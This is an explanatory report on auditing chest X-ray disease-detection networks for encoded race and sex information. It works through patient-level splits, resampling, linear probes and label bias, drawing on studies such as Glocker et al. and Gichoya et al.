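# Checking whether race or sex is encoded in the embeddings of disease-detection networks: linear probes, principal components and logit comparisons

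## Disease-detection networks, their embeddings, and three questions about race and sex

A disease-detection network is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each of several conditions. Developers train it on images paired with diagnoses. They usually leave the patient's race and sex out of the inputs, but the network may encode both anyway, because the image contains information about them and ordinary training does not penalise the network for retaining it. Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern. An auditor therefore wants to know whether the network encodes this information and whether the information affects the diagnosis. These two questions are easy to confuse, and much of the literature is about distinguishing them.

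### One X-ray through a DenseNet-121

Many of the audits examine a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. Its layers slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The layers are grouped into blocks, and each layer in a block receives the maps of all the layers before it and adds 32 of its own.

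For a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray, the first convolution produces 64 maps, which a pooling step shrinks to 56 by 56. Four blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers follow. Between blocks, a transition layer halves the number of maps, their height and their width. The first block increases the number of maps from 64 to 256, the second from 128 to 512, the third from 256 to 1,024, and the fourth from 512 to 1,024. The final maps are 7 by 7, and the network averages each one into a single number, which gives 1,024 numbers for the whole image. A larger X-ray gives larger final maps but still 1,024 numbers.

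That list is the embedding, and the layers that produce it are the backbone. As Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the numbers in the embedding carry no semantic information, so nobody can check for race by looking up a single entry.

One layer remains, the prediction layer. For each condition $j$ it holds 1,024 weights $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$, and it computes

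$$z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j,$$

where $h$ is the embedding. The result $z_j$ is the logit, the raw score for that condition. With the 14 labels that the common chest X-ray datasets share, the layer has 14 × 1,024 weights and 14 constants, or 14,350 numbers in all. A sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then squeezes each logit into a probability: a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of −1.2 becomes 0.23. A patient can have several conditions at once, so the network treats the 14 probabilities separately and they need not add up to one.

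The sigmoid never changes the order of two scores. Any effect of race or sex on a diagnosis must already appear in the logit, which is only a weighted sum of the embedding's components.

### Thresholds and error rates

Someone must set a decision threshold to turn a probability into a yes or a no. Suppose the network scores nine X-rays, four showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and five without it. It gives the four diseased images 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45, and the five disease-free images 0.62, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four diseased images, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.75, and one of the five disease-free images, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 flags all four diseased images and two disease-free ones, raising the TPR to 1.00 and the FPR to 0.40.

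The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores above a randomly chosen disease-free one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the diseased image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

If nine patients from another group have the same scores, each lowered by 0.10, the ranking within the group and its AUROC stay the same. At the shared threshold of 0.55, however, the TPR drops to 0.50 and the FPR to 0, so the network misses more of the sick patients in this group even though it ranks both groups equally well. Glocker and colleagues therefore report TPR and FPR for each subgroup alongside AUROC, at a single threshold chosen to give an FPR of 0.20 over the whole patient population.

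### CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and what "race" means in them

Most of the evidence comes from two public collections of chest X-rays. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, released 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. They compared several network designs on these images and chose DenseNet-121 because it performed best. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,827 imaging studies of emergency-department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016.

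The image labels come from software that read the written reports and marked each of 14 observations as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Twelve of the observations are pathologies, one is the presence of support devices such as tubes, and one is "no finding", which the software assigns when it finds no pathology that is present or uncertain. The quality varies a good deal by label. On 687 of the Boston reports that a radiologist checked by hand, Johnson and colleagues found that the software's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.973 for pleural effusion and 0.531 for "no finding". The second figure is rough because only 30 of the checked reports were in the "no finding" category. Some of the best-known claims about racial gaps rely on the "no finding" label.

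*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) defines race as a social, political and legal construct that involves both how others see a person and how the person identifies. It uses patients' self-reported race as the label and does not treat race as a stand-in for genetic ancestry. A network that predicts "race" in these data is predicting the category that a patient chose or a hospital recorded.

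Gichoya and colleagues kept only Asian, Black and White patients. They left out groups too small to analyse, such as Native American patients, and excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that the race categories in the CheXpert demographic file include Hispanic patients, so a "White" label there covers more than one population. Gichoya and colleagues list race as unknown for 28% of CheXpert patients and 15% of those in MIMIC-CXR.

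Researchers using MIMIC-CXR have to get patients' race from a linked database of hospital admissions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, assign each patient the category that appears most often across their admissions, which implies that a patient's recorded race can differ between admissions. Sex labels are less troublesome, but their source also varies. According to Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, patients reported their own sex in MIMIC-CXR, while clinicians assigned it in CheXpert.

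After exclusions, Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 images from 42,884 patients in CheXpert and 183,207 images from 43,209 patients in MIMIC-CXR. White patients account for 78% of the CheXpert images and 77% of the MIMIC-CXR images.

### Why the question arose

Two findings, published within six months of each other, made the question urgent.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNets on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and all three combined, then measured underdiagnosis, which they define as the FPR for "no finding". A positive for this label means a healthy patient, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR the rate was higher for female, Black and Hispanic patients, for patients under 20, and for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. CheXpert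 and the combined data showed the same pattern for sex and age. In the NIH data, male patients and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the test set held only 37 "no finding" images from the over-80s. The evidence on race came from MIMIC-CXR alone, since the researchers had no race records for the other two collections.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer healthy patients wrongly called sick. General noise would raise both kinds of error. The network was instead biased towards calling patients in these groups healthy, as it would be if their scores were all shifted by the same amount. They warn that the labels, which come from clinical reports, may already contain the same bias.

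Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race itself and reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They tested whether body-mass index, disease labels and similar confounders could explain this performance, and none came close. Radiologists had tacitly assumed that the task was nearly impossible. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, on 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by age, sex and race. The radiologists did fairly well on sex and barely better than chance on race. Yang and colleagues also found underdiagnosis of female, younger and Black patients again, in a model that had learned from images and reports without any disease labels.

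The two findings together do not show that networks use race and therefore diagnose some groups worse. Gichoya and colleagues come close to this conclusion, writing that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but their experiments show only that race is predictable. The evidence of disparities came from earlier studies, including work by Seyyed-Kalantari, a co-author of the paper. Kim and colleagues describe the reasoning as a chain in which the network encodes the attribute, the encoded attribute biases the prediction, and the biased prediction produces a gap between groups. They note that the step from encoding to bias has the least direct evidence. Sharma (2026) similarly objects in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that earlier audits measured what models encode or how their performance varies across groups, but did not test whether the disease prediction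 depends on the attribute.

### Recoverable, prominent, used

In this report, an attribute such as race or sex is recoverable if a simple classifier trained on the embeddings can predict it for patients outside its training data. It is prominent if it accounts for much of the variation among embeddings, so that the groups separate along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It is used if information about it changes the network's disease prediction.

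Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An embedding has 1,024 dimensions, and two groups can separate cleanly along a direction that holds a tiny share of the total variance, so an attribute can be recoverable without being prominent. The prediction layer can still use the attribute by putting a heavy weight on that direction, and it can give little or no weight to a direction that holds much more of the variance. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average embeddings of two groups, and $w_j$ is the prediction layer's weight vector for condition $j$, the difference between the groups' average logits for that condition is $w_j \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. This difference is zero when $w_j$ is perpendicular to $\mu_1 - \mu_2$, however far apart the averages are.

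A performance gap between subgroups is a difference in the network's errors, not in its embedding. It can have causes unrelated to the network reading race from the image, such as less accurate labels for one group.

Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a network learns to tell orange objects from blue ones. Each object is either a circle or a cross and has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Colour stands for disease and shape for race, and the auditor wants to know whether the network relies on shape.

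In scenario A, colour depends only on $x_1$ and shape only on $x_2$. A network trained to predict colour does not need $x_2$. If its embedding contains only $x_1$, a classifier trained to read shape from that embedding fails, and the auditor can safely conclude that the network does not use shape to predict colour.

Scenario B puts both features to work in both tasks. Some coordinates (chosen here for the arithmetic) show how:

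| Object | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Colour score $x_1 + x_2$ | Shape score $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange circle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Orange cross | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Blue circle | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Blue cross | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The sum of the two features gives colour and their difference gives shape. An orange circle and an orange cross get the same colour score, so shape doesn't affect the colour prediction. But the embedding has to contain both features, so new weights trained on it can predict shape without error.

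In scenario C, the data contain only orange circles at (1, 1) and blue crosses at (−1, −1), so shape and colour are perfectly correlated. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ separates both the colours and the shapes, and we cannot tell from these data whether a network relies on colour or shape. Real cases lie between B and C, with partial correlation.

A linear probe is a classifier that the auditor trains on the frozen embeddings to predict the attribute. Glocker and colleagues call this procedure the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). The probe classifies shape perfectly in both B and C, one of which is harmless, so the auditor cannot tell from its accuracy which scenario holds. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to "a diagnostic test that has 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity".

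The probe is still worth running because it is sensitive. A logit is a linear score computed from the embedding, so if one group's logits were systematically higher than another's, they would predict the group better than chance, and a well-trained probe should do at least as well. If a probe trained on enough data finds nothing, the embedding contains little information about the group that the prediction layer could use.

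### The order of the checks

The auditor first resamples the test images so that patient groups match in age and in how often they have each disease, because those differences alone can separate the groups in an embedding or a score. A linear probe then shows whether race or sex can be recovered from the embeddings. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels, shows whether the attribute is prominent. Next, the auditor compares the matched groups' disease logits, which is the first step to involve the prediction layer. A difference in logits may still reflect sicker patients in one group, or a disease that looks different in that group. The auditor therefore also removes the linearly decodable information about the attribute from the embeddings, refits the disease classifier and measures how much accuracy it loses.

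## Building a test set in which the groups can be compared

The linear probe, the principal components and the logit comparison all use one table with a row for each X-ray. Each row holds the embedding, the logits, a patient identifier and whatever the hospital recorded about the patient. To prepare it, the auditor splits the data by patient, freezes the network, saves the embedding from a chosen layer, attaches the race and sex labels, tabulates what else differs between the groups, and finally resamples to even out those differences.

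### Splitting by patient and counting patients

Many patients have several X-rays. The samples that Glocker and colleagues used average three per patient in CheXpert and just over four in MIMIC-CXR. If an auditor assigns images to training and test sets at random, many patients will end up in both. A pacemaker or a curved spine can then link a test image to the same person's training images, and a probe can predict race well on the test set without learning anything that applies to new patients. All of a patient's images must therefore go into the same set. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the race-recognition study by Gichoya and colleagues, describes a split by patient identifier of 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. Glocker and colleagues reused the study's splits, which gave them 12,866 CheXpert test patients with 38,240 images.

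The audit images should also come from patients who were not in the disease network's training set, because a network can fit its training images more closely than new ones. This is harder to guarantee for a large pretrained model. Kim and colleagues excluded three chest X-ray models from their main analysis because the models' pretraining data overlapped with MIMIC-CXR.

A patient-level split prevents leakage, but images of the same patient are still correlated. The 2,746 test scans of Black patients in CheXpert come from 879 people, and a second X-ray of the same person taken a day later adds little information. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ the number of images per patient and $\rho$ the correlation between images of the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen for illustration, the 2,746 scans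 are equivalent to about 1,330 independent ones.

Images from the same patient are not independent, which affects the error bars. Glocker and colleagues used bootstrapping, which redraws the test data many times to see how much a result varies. For Black patients in CheXpert, they give a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.88 for the TPR on "no finding". That is almost exactly the interval for 312 independent images, the number of "no finding" scans from Black patients, so it is probably too narrow. An auditor can avoid this by redrawing patients, each with all of their images.

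Doctors also X-ray sicker patients more often, so a table with one row per image over-represents them. Kim and colleagues tested how much this affected their ranking of 24 patient attributes by strength of association with ten X-ray findings. Weighting each image by one over the patient's number of images barely changed the ranking (rank correlation of 0.96 with the unweighted version). Keeping one random image per patient changed it more (0.76). Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, kept one image per patient from the outset. That is the simplest solution, but it would cut the number of images from Black patients in the CheXpert test set from 2,746 to 879.

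### Freezing the network, choosing the layer, attaching the labels

Freezing the network keeps its weights fixed from this point on. The auditor must also switch it to evaluation mode, because a DenseNet-121 contains batch-normalisation layers. In training mode, these layers rescale an image's values using the other images in the same batch, so the same X-ray would get a different embedding depending on the batch. The images need the same resizing and normalisation as in training. One pass through the data can then save each image's embedding and its 14 logits.

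Auditors usually take embeddings from the layer that feeds the prediction layer. Earlier layers may hold information about race or sex that later layers discard, so a probe there doesn't show what information the diagnosis could use. The choice is less obvious in some networks. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) replaced the DenseNet's final layer with a small network that has 384 hidden units. The disease score is then a weighted sum of the 384 hidden values, not of the 1,024 numbers before them, so an auditor who wants to relate the embedding to the logit should save the 384 values.

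Limiting the test set to patients with race labels does not remove patients at random. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the Boston hospital recorded race only for patients admitted to intensive care, which leaves about 100,000 MIMIC-CXR images without it. Those images come from patients seen only in the emergency department. Dropping them probably makes the sample sicker, so the auditor should record how many images are dropped and compare their disease rates with those of the images that remain.

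### How the groups differ in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

Glocker and colleagues report the make-up of their two samples as follows. The percentages are shares of scans.

| | CheXpert: White | Asian | Black | MIMIC-CXR: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 33,338 | 6,642 | 2,904 | 32,756 | 1,881 | 8,572 |
| Share of all scans | 78% | 15% | 7% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Mean age (years) | 64 | 61 | 56 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
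| Female | 40% | 43% | 49% | 43% | 44% | 60% |
| "No finding" | 8% | 9% | 10% | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Pleural effusion | 41% | 42% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 16% |

Black patients are on average 5 to 8 years younger than the other two groups in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR. In both datasets they have fewer effusions and more "no finding" labels. The hospitals differ even more than the groups do. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study from Seyyed-Kalantari's group, describes CheXpert as weighted towards specialist hospital cases, while MIMIC-CXR comes from an emergency department.

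Age accounts for only part of the difference in disease between the groups. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) gives the CheXpert "no finding" rate for women by age and race. Over the age of 40, it is 7% for White, 9% for Asian and 9% for Black patients. Under 40, it is 15%, 14% and 21%. If an auditor matched the groups on age alone, young Black women in the test set would still be more likely than young White women to have no finding.

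Disease rates can affect the FPR for "no finding", even though it counts only sick patients, because "sick" covers many conditions and some are easier to miss than others. Suppose a network ignores race and wrongly labels as healthy 10% of the images with an effusion and 30% of the images with only other findings (both figures are invented). In CheXpert, effusions appear in 45% of the White patients' images with a finding and 37% of the Black patients'. The FPR for "no finding" is then 0.21 for White patients and 0.23 for Black patients, although the network misses each condition at the same rate in both groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw something similar in their own results, where the patients whom their networks wrongly called healthy had proportionally more lung lesions and fewer effusions than sick patients in general.

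### What else travels with race

An X-ray may also show features that differ between racial groups but are not recorded in the table. Researchers disagree about how much these features contribute to a network's ability to predict race.

Gichoya and colleagues tested how well race could be predicted from recorded variables without the images. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55. The preprint reports that body-mass index and race are statistically associated, but an association in a very large sample may be of little use for prediction. Disease labels gave between 0.54 and 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and between 0.52 and 0.57 in CheXpert. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while networks trained on the images exceeded 0.95. Testing these networks only on images with no finding gave an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.95, about the same as for the whole dataset.

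Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion for echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks on videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, and varied how strongly race was correlated with age or sex in the training data. With the sexes balanced across racial groups, a network separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.57. When nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others were women, the AUROC rose to 0.84, and correlating race with age in the same way gave 0.85. Varying the racial mix instead barely changed how well the networks predicted sex and age. A list of each patient's other illnesses, without any video, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai network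 did.

Duffy and colleagues also report that race prediction did not generalise well between the two hospitals. The Stanford network's AUROC for race fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 at Stanford to between 0.63 and 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. This drop is limited evidence that the race signal is unreliable, because the AUROC for sex, which they treat as a reliable signal, fell by just as much, from 0.93 to 0.85. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai on the same heart view, whose AUROC for race never exceeded 0.60.

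The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Duffy and colleagues showed that a confounder can produce race prediction when it is strongly correlated with race in the training data. In their real data, sex and race were only weakly correlated (58.5% of White patients were men, against 54.1% of Black patients), and balancing the sexes lowered the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.57. Race prediction from heart ultrasound was weak, and the recorded illnesses could account for most of it. In chest X-rays, the recorded variables leave a gap of about 0.3 in AUROC unexplained. Gichoya and colleagues' test is still less conclusive than it looks, because it can only rule out the recorded variables, and a network may detect age or body build from an image more precisely than a hospital record describes them.

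Gichoya and colleagues' combined model doesn't include how the hospital took the X-ray. They found that race stayed predictable when they trained on images from a single machine type or a single hospital site. But for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they assume that the hospitals imaged all patients by the same process, "presumably independently of race". This assumption could fail if the proportion of patients too ill to stand differs by race. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, in which the beam passes from back to front. Those who are too ill to stand get an anteroposterior (AP) one, often from a portable machine at the bedside, and their hearts look larger in it. In Kim and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, 60.5% of the images are portable AP views.

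*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that, among 112,104 X-rays from the NIH, AP images had higher odds of being labeled with effusion, consolidation and several other abnormalities after adjustment for age and sex. The odds were more than three times as high for consolidation. The analysis is observational and does not examine race, and much of the effect probably arises because sicker patients are X-rayed in bed. If a hospital images one racial group at the bedside more often than another, the view will predict both race and disease. Sutariya and Petersen address part of the problem by dropping side views, but AP and PA images remain mixed. Both datasets record the view, so the auditor can tabulate it by race and treat it like age.

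### Resampling with replacement

Resampling builds a new test set from the old one by drawing images at random, putting each back after it is drawn, and favouring the kinds of patient that a group has too few of. Glocker and colleagues used it to equalise the size, ages and disease rates of the three racial groups. One way to do it is to sort the test images by racial group $g$, age band $a$ and disease status $d$. Let $n_{g,a,d}$ be the number of images in each cell, and let $\pi_{a,d}$ be the share of each age and disease combination that the auditor wants in every group. Within group $g$, each image then gets the probability

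$$w_{g,a,d} = \frac{\pi_{a,d}}{n_{g,a,d}}$$

of selection at each draw. The selection probabilities in a cell add up to $\pi_{a,d}$, so every group has the same expected mix, and drawing the same number of images from each group makes the groups equal in size.

In CheXpert, 15% of the images of White women under 40 have no finding, compared with 21% for Black women in the same age band. If the auditor sets a target of 15% for both groups, each "no finding" image from a Black woman should be drawn 0.15/0.21 = 0.71 times as often as in a simple random draw, and each of the other images from Black women 0.85/0.79 = 1.08 times as often. Any common target makes the groups comparable, but the resulting error rates apply to a population with the target's mix, so it makes sense to choose a target that resembles the mix among the patients the network will be used on.

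The effect on "no finding" was large. These are Glocker and colleagues' rates before and after resampling, at a threshold set for an FPR of 0.20 over all patients:

| | FPR, original | FPR, resampled | TPR, original | TPR, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: White | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert: Asian | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert: Black | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
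| MIMIC-CXR: White | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MIMIC-CXR: Asian | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR: Black | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

After resampling, the gap in FPR disappears in CheXpert, and the spread between the groups in MIMIC-CXR shrinks from eight points to two. Resampling removes a shift in where the groups' scores fall relative to the threshold, but it barely changes any group's AUROC, which measures how well the network ranks patients. For pleural effusion, a shift for Black patients remains after resampling.

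In a second experiment, Glocker and colleagues tested each dataset with the network trained on the other. The FPR for Black patients on "no finding" was again 0.23 in CheXpert and 0.25 in MIMIC-CXR, although the two networks had learned from quite different patient populations. They conclude that the gaps may come from the composition of the test sets and not from bias in the networks. This is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out a bias that the two datasets share, and both got their labels from the same kind of software applied to American radiologists' reports.

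A resampled test set no longer matches the patients a hospital sees, however. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a group whose sick members are more often told they are healthy is at a disadvantage even if the cause is a difference in disease rates. An audit should report the rates from both the original and the resampled test sets, because the original rates describe what would happen to the hospital's patients and the resampled ones help to explain why.

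Resampling to balance race, age and disease can also change how the sexes compare. In CheXpert, men and women had the same TPR for "no finding" before resampling, 0.79, but afterwards it was 0.82 for men and 0.78 for women. Resampling had changed which men and women were in the test set. An auditor who wants to compare the sexes should build a test set balanced for that comparison rather than reuse the one built for race.

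The second side effect of resampling is that it makes estimates look more precise than they are. To draw as many images of Black patients as there are of White patients in the CheXpert test set, the auditor would have to use each Black patient's image about 11 times on average. After resampling, the 95% interval for the Black patients' TPR on "no finding" narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82. An interval that narrow would normally take thousands of positive images, but there were still only 312. Redrawing the patients in each bootstrap round, then repeating the resampling, gives an interval that reflects the actual number of patients.

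Resampling can balance groups only on recorded variables. It can equalise view position if the auditor includes it, but not the severity of an effusion or how long a patient waited before seeking care. Kim and colleagues linked MIMIC-CXR to diagnosis codes for conditions such as heart failure, but CheXpert has no such records, so it cannot be balanced on those conditions. Each added variable also multiplies the number of cells, and if a cell has only two Asian patients, resampling repeats those two many times. Matching on age and sex when testing whether the diagnosis depends on race has the same limit.

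### When the labels are wrong

Resampling on disease status relies on the disease labels. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, the groups will still differ in true disease status even when their labelled rates match.

Bernhardt and colleagues made this the main point of a letter to *Nature Medicine* about Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' underdiagnosis study. They distinguish population shift (groups differ in size or age) and prevalence shift (groups differ in disease rates) from annotation shift, in which the same appearance is labelled differently in different groups. Under population and prevalence shift, the relation between image and disease stays intact, and resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds can correct the results. Under annotation shift, the data contain no correct relation to recover, and the main remedy is to relabel the images. In a second letter, *Confounding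 factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen and Liu make a related argument.

Biased test labels can make a more accurate network score worse. In a group of 600 patients, 400 might be healthy and 200 sick, with doctors having overlooked the disease in 100 of the sick patients, so that 500 images are labelled "no finding". A network that classifies every image correctly would classify only 400 of those 500 as healthy. Its TPR for "no finding" would be 0.80, and it would appear to perform worse on this group than on one with accurate labels. A network that has learned the doctors' mistake would classify all 500 as healthy and reach a TPR of 1.0, while missing 100 sick people. Bernhardt and colleagues add that the study needed accurate test labels to interpret its gaps as underdiagnosis. But it drew training and test data at random from the same source, so if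 the test labels are accurate, the training labels are too, and it becomes unclear where the network learned the bias.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had warned of biased labels themselves, give a partial answer. The FPR for "no finding" is calculated only over patients labeled as sick. When it is higher for Black patients, the network is missing a larger share of the patients whose disease doctors caught, in addition to any the doctors missed. The researchers call this bias amplification. The argument holds if the "sick" labels are reliable in every group and the groups have a similar mix of diseases, but the resampling results suggest that the mix differs.

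Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how biased labels affect disease classifiers. In several medical imaging datasets, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them against the original labels. The effect depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a classifier trained to predict the group had an AUROC below 0.9, because the network had to learn one rule for everybody and the correct labels outweighed the false ones. Where the groups were easy to separate, the network could learn a different rule for each, and accuracy tended to fall more for the mislabelled group. Label bias is therefore more dangerous in chest X-rays, where the AUROC for race was 0.94 in CheXpert and 0.95 in MIMIC-CXR,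 and the AUROC for sex was at least 0.98 in both. The experiment treated the datasets' original labels as correct, though they may contain errors of their own.

Those errors are common. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling software had marked "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity they considered. The radiologist agreed with the software 64.1% of the time. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. Labels were most accurate for patients aged 18 to 40 and least accurate for those over 80. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) also reports evidence of widespread label errors in these databases.

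Finding no difference by ethnicity is mildly reassuring for audits of race, but with about 200 reports in each cell, a difference of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The radiologist also saw only the text of the reports, so the check can catch the software's errors in reading them but not diseases that the reporting doctor overlooked. Because Black patients in both datasets are younger, differences in label quality by age can also appear as differences by race unless the auditor balances age.

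Finding the doctors' own errors requires going back to the images or using evidence from outside the radiology department. Zhang and colleagues used outside evidence, linking the X-rays to hospital records to check whether patients with the same "no finding" score had the same chance of surviving their stay and of going home within a set number of days. Black and White patients with equal scores had similar death rates. Patients recorded as "Other" died more often than expected from their scores and had longer stays. Among patients with the same score, length of stay also differed by age, but Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was biased labels or ordinary differences in the care of older patients.

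## Training a linear probe for race or sex

The linear probe is a logistic regression that can be fitted quickly to the saved embeddings. Choosing a baseline for its score takes more work, because a probe on almost any image network, even an untrained one, predicts race and sex better than chance.

### The procedure

1. Extract the embeddings. Call the 1,024 saved numbers for image $i$ its embedding $x_i$, and keep the patient-level split into training, validation and test sets. With fewer patients, five-fold cross-validation wastes less data. Sharma divides the patients into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every patient has a score from a probe that never saw them.

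2. Standardise on the training data. For each position $k$ in the embedding, compute the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ over the training images, and replace $x_{ik}$ with $\tilde{x}_{ik} = (x_{ik} - m_k)/s_k$. Use the same $m_k$ and $s_k$ for the validation and test images. Without this step, the penalty in step 3 would fall hardest on positions that happen to hold small numbers, since they need large weights to have any effect.

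3. Fit the regularised logistic regression. For sex, let $a_i$ be 1 for female and 0 for male patients. The model is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(v \cdot \tilde{x}_i + c)})$, and fitting means finding the weights $v$ and constant $c$ that minimise

$$L(v,c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a_i \log p_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises confident wrong answers, and the last term penalises large weights. With three racial groups, each group $g$ has its own weights $v_g$ and constant $c_g$, and its probability is $e^{v_g \cdot \tilde{x}_i + c_g}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over the three groups. The sex probe has 1,025 numbers to fit and the race probe has 3,075. $\lambda$ is chosen on the validation patients.

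4. Score the held-out patients with the fitted weights. For race, each image gets three probabilities that add up to one.

5. Compute a one-vs-rest AUROC for each group, with an interval. To get the figure for Black patients, count their images as positives and all others as negatives, and rank them by the predicted probability of "Black". Then redraw the test patients with replacement, each with all of their images, recompute the AUROC, and repeat 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

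Software often sets the penalty through a constant $C$ that multiplies the summed loss, so that $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$. Sharma uses $C=1$. On the 76,205 CheXpert training images, that would make $\lambda$ about 0.000013, a very light penalty. The same setting gives a much heavier penalty on a few hundred images. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe a different way to limit overfitting in the preprint of their study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They replaced the prediction layer with a new one, trained it by gradient descent (Adam, learning rate 0.001), and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

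Resampling patients rather than images matters more for a race probe than for disease scores, because every X-ray of a patient has the same race label. Glocker and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients in CheXpert, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.79, which is the width expected from 2,746 independent images. If each patient's images all got nearly the same score, the sample would effectively be 879 patients, and the interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.80. To compare two networks, the auditor can bootstrap the difference between them on the same resampled patients, as Sharma does, which removes much of the noise they share.

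The auditor should also score the probe on the resampled test set. Black patients in the CheXpert test set are on average seven years younger than White patients, with a standard deviation of about 16 years in both groups. If ages followed a normal curve, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.62. An embedding that encodes age will therefore appear to encode race slightly, even if it encodes nothing else about race. Applying the same resampling weights when fitting the probe stops it from relying on age.

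### Why accuracy misleads

In the CheXpert test set, 78% of images come from White patients and 7% from Black patients. A classifier that labels everyone White is therefore right for 78% of images, and one that never answers "Black" is right about whether the patient is Black for 93% of them. Neither has learned to tell the groups apart, and both have an AUROC of 0.5.

A probe that has learned something about race can still be less accurate than one that never answers "Black". At the threshold that Glocker and colleagues chose, the probe on their disease network correctly flagged 70% of the images from Black patients and wrongly flagged 28% of the others. With 2,746 images from Black patients and 35,494 others, its accuracy is 72%, compared with 93% for never answering "Black". Only 16% of the flagged images come from Black patients. So the probe's AUROC of 0.78 means that the groups differ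 on average, but the probe falls well short of identifying an individual's race.

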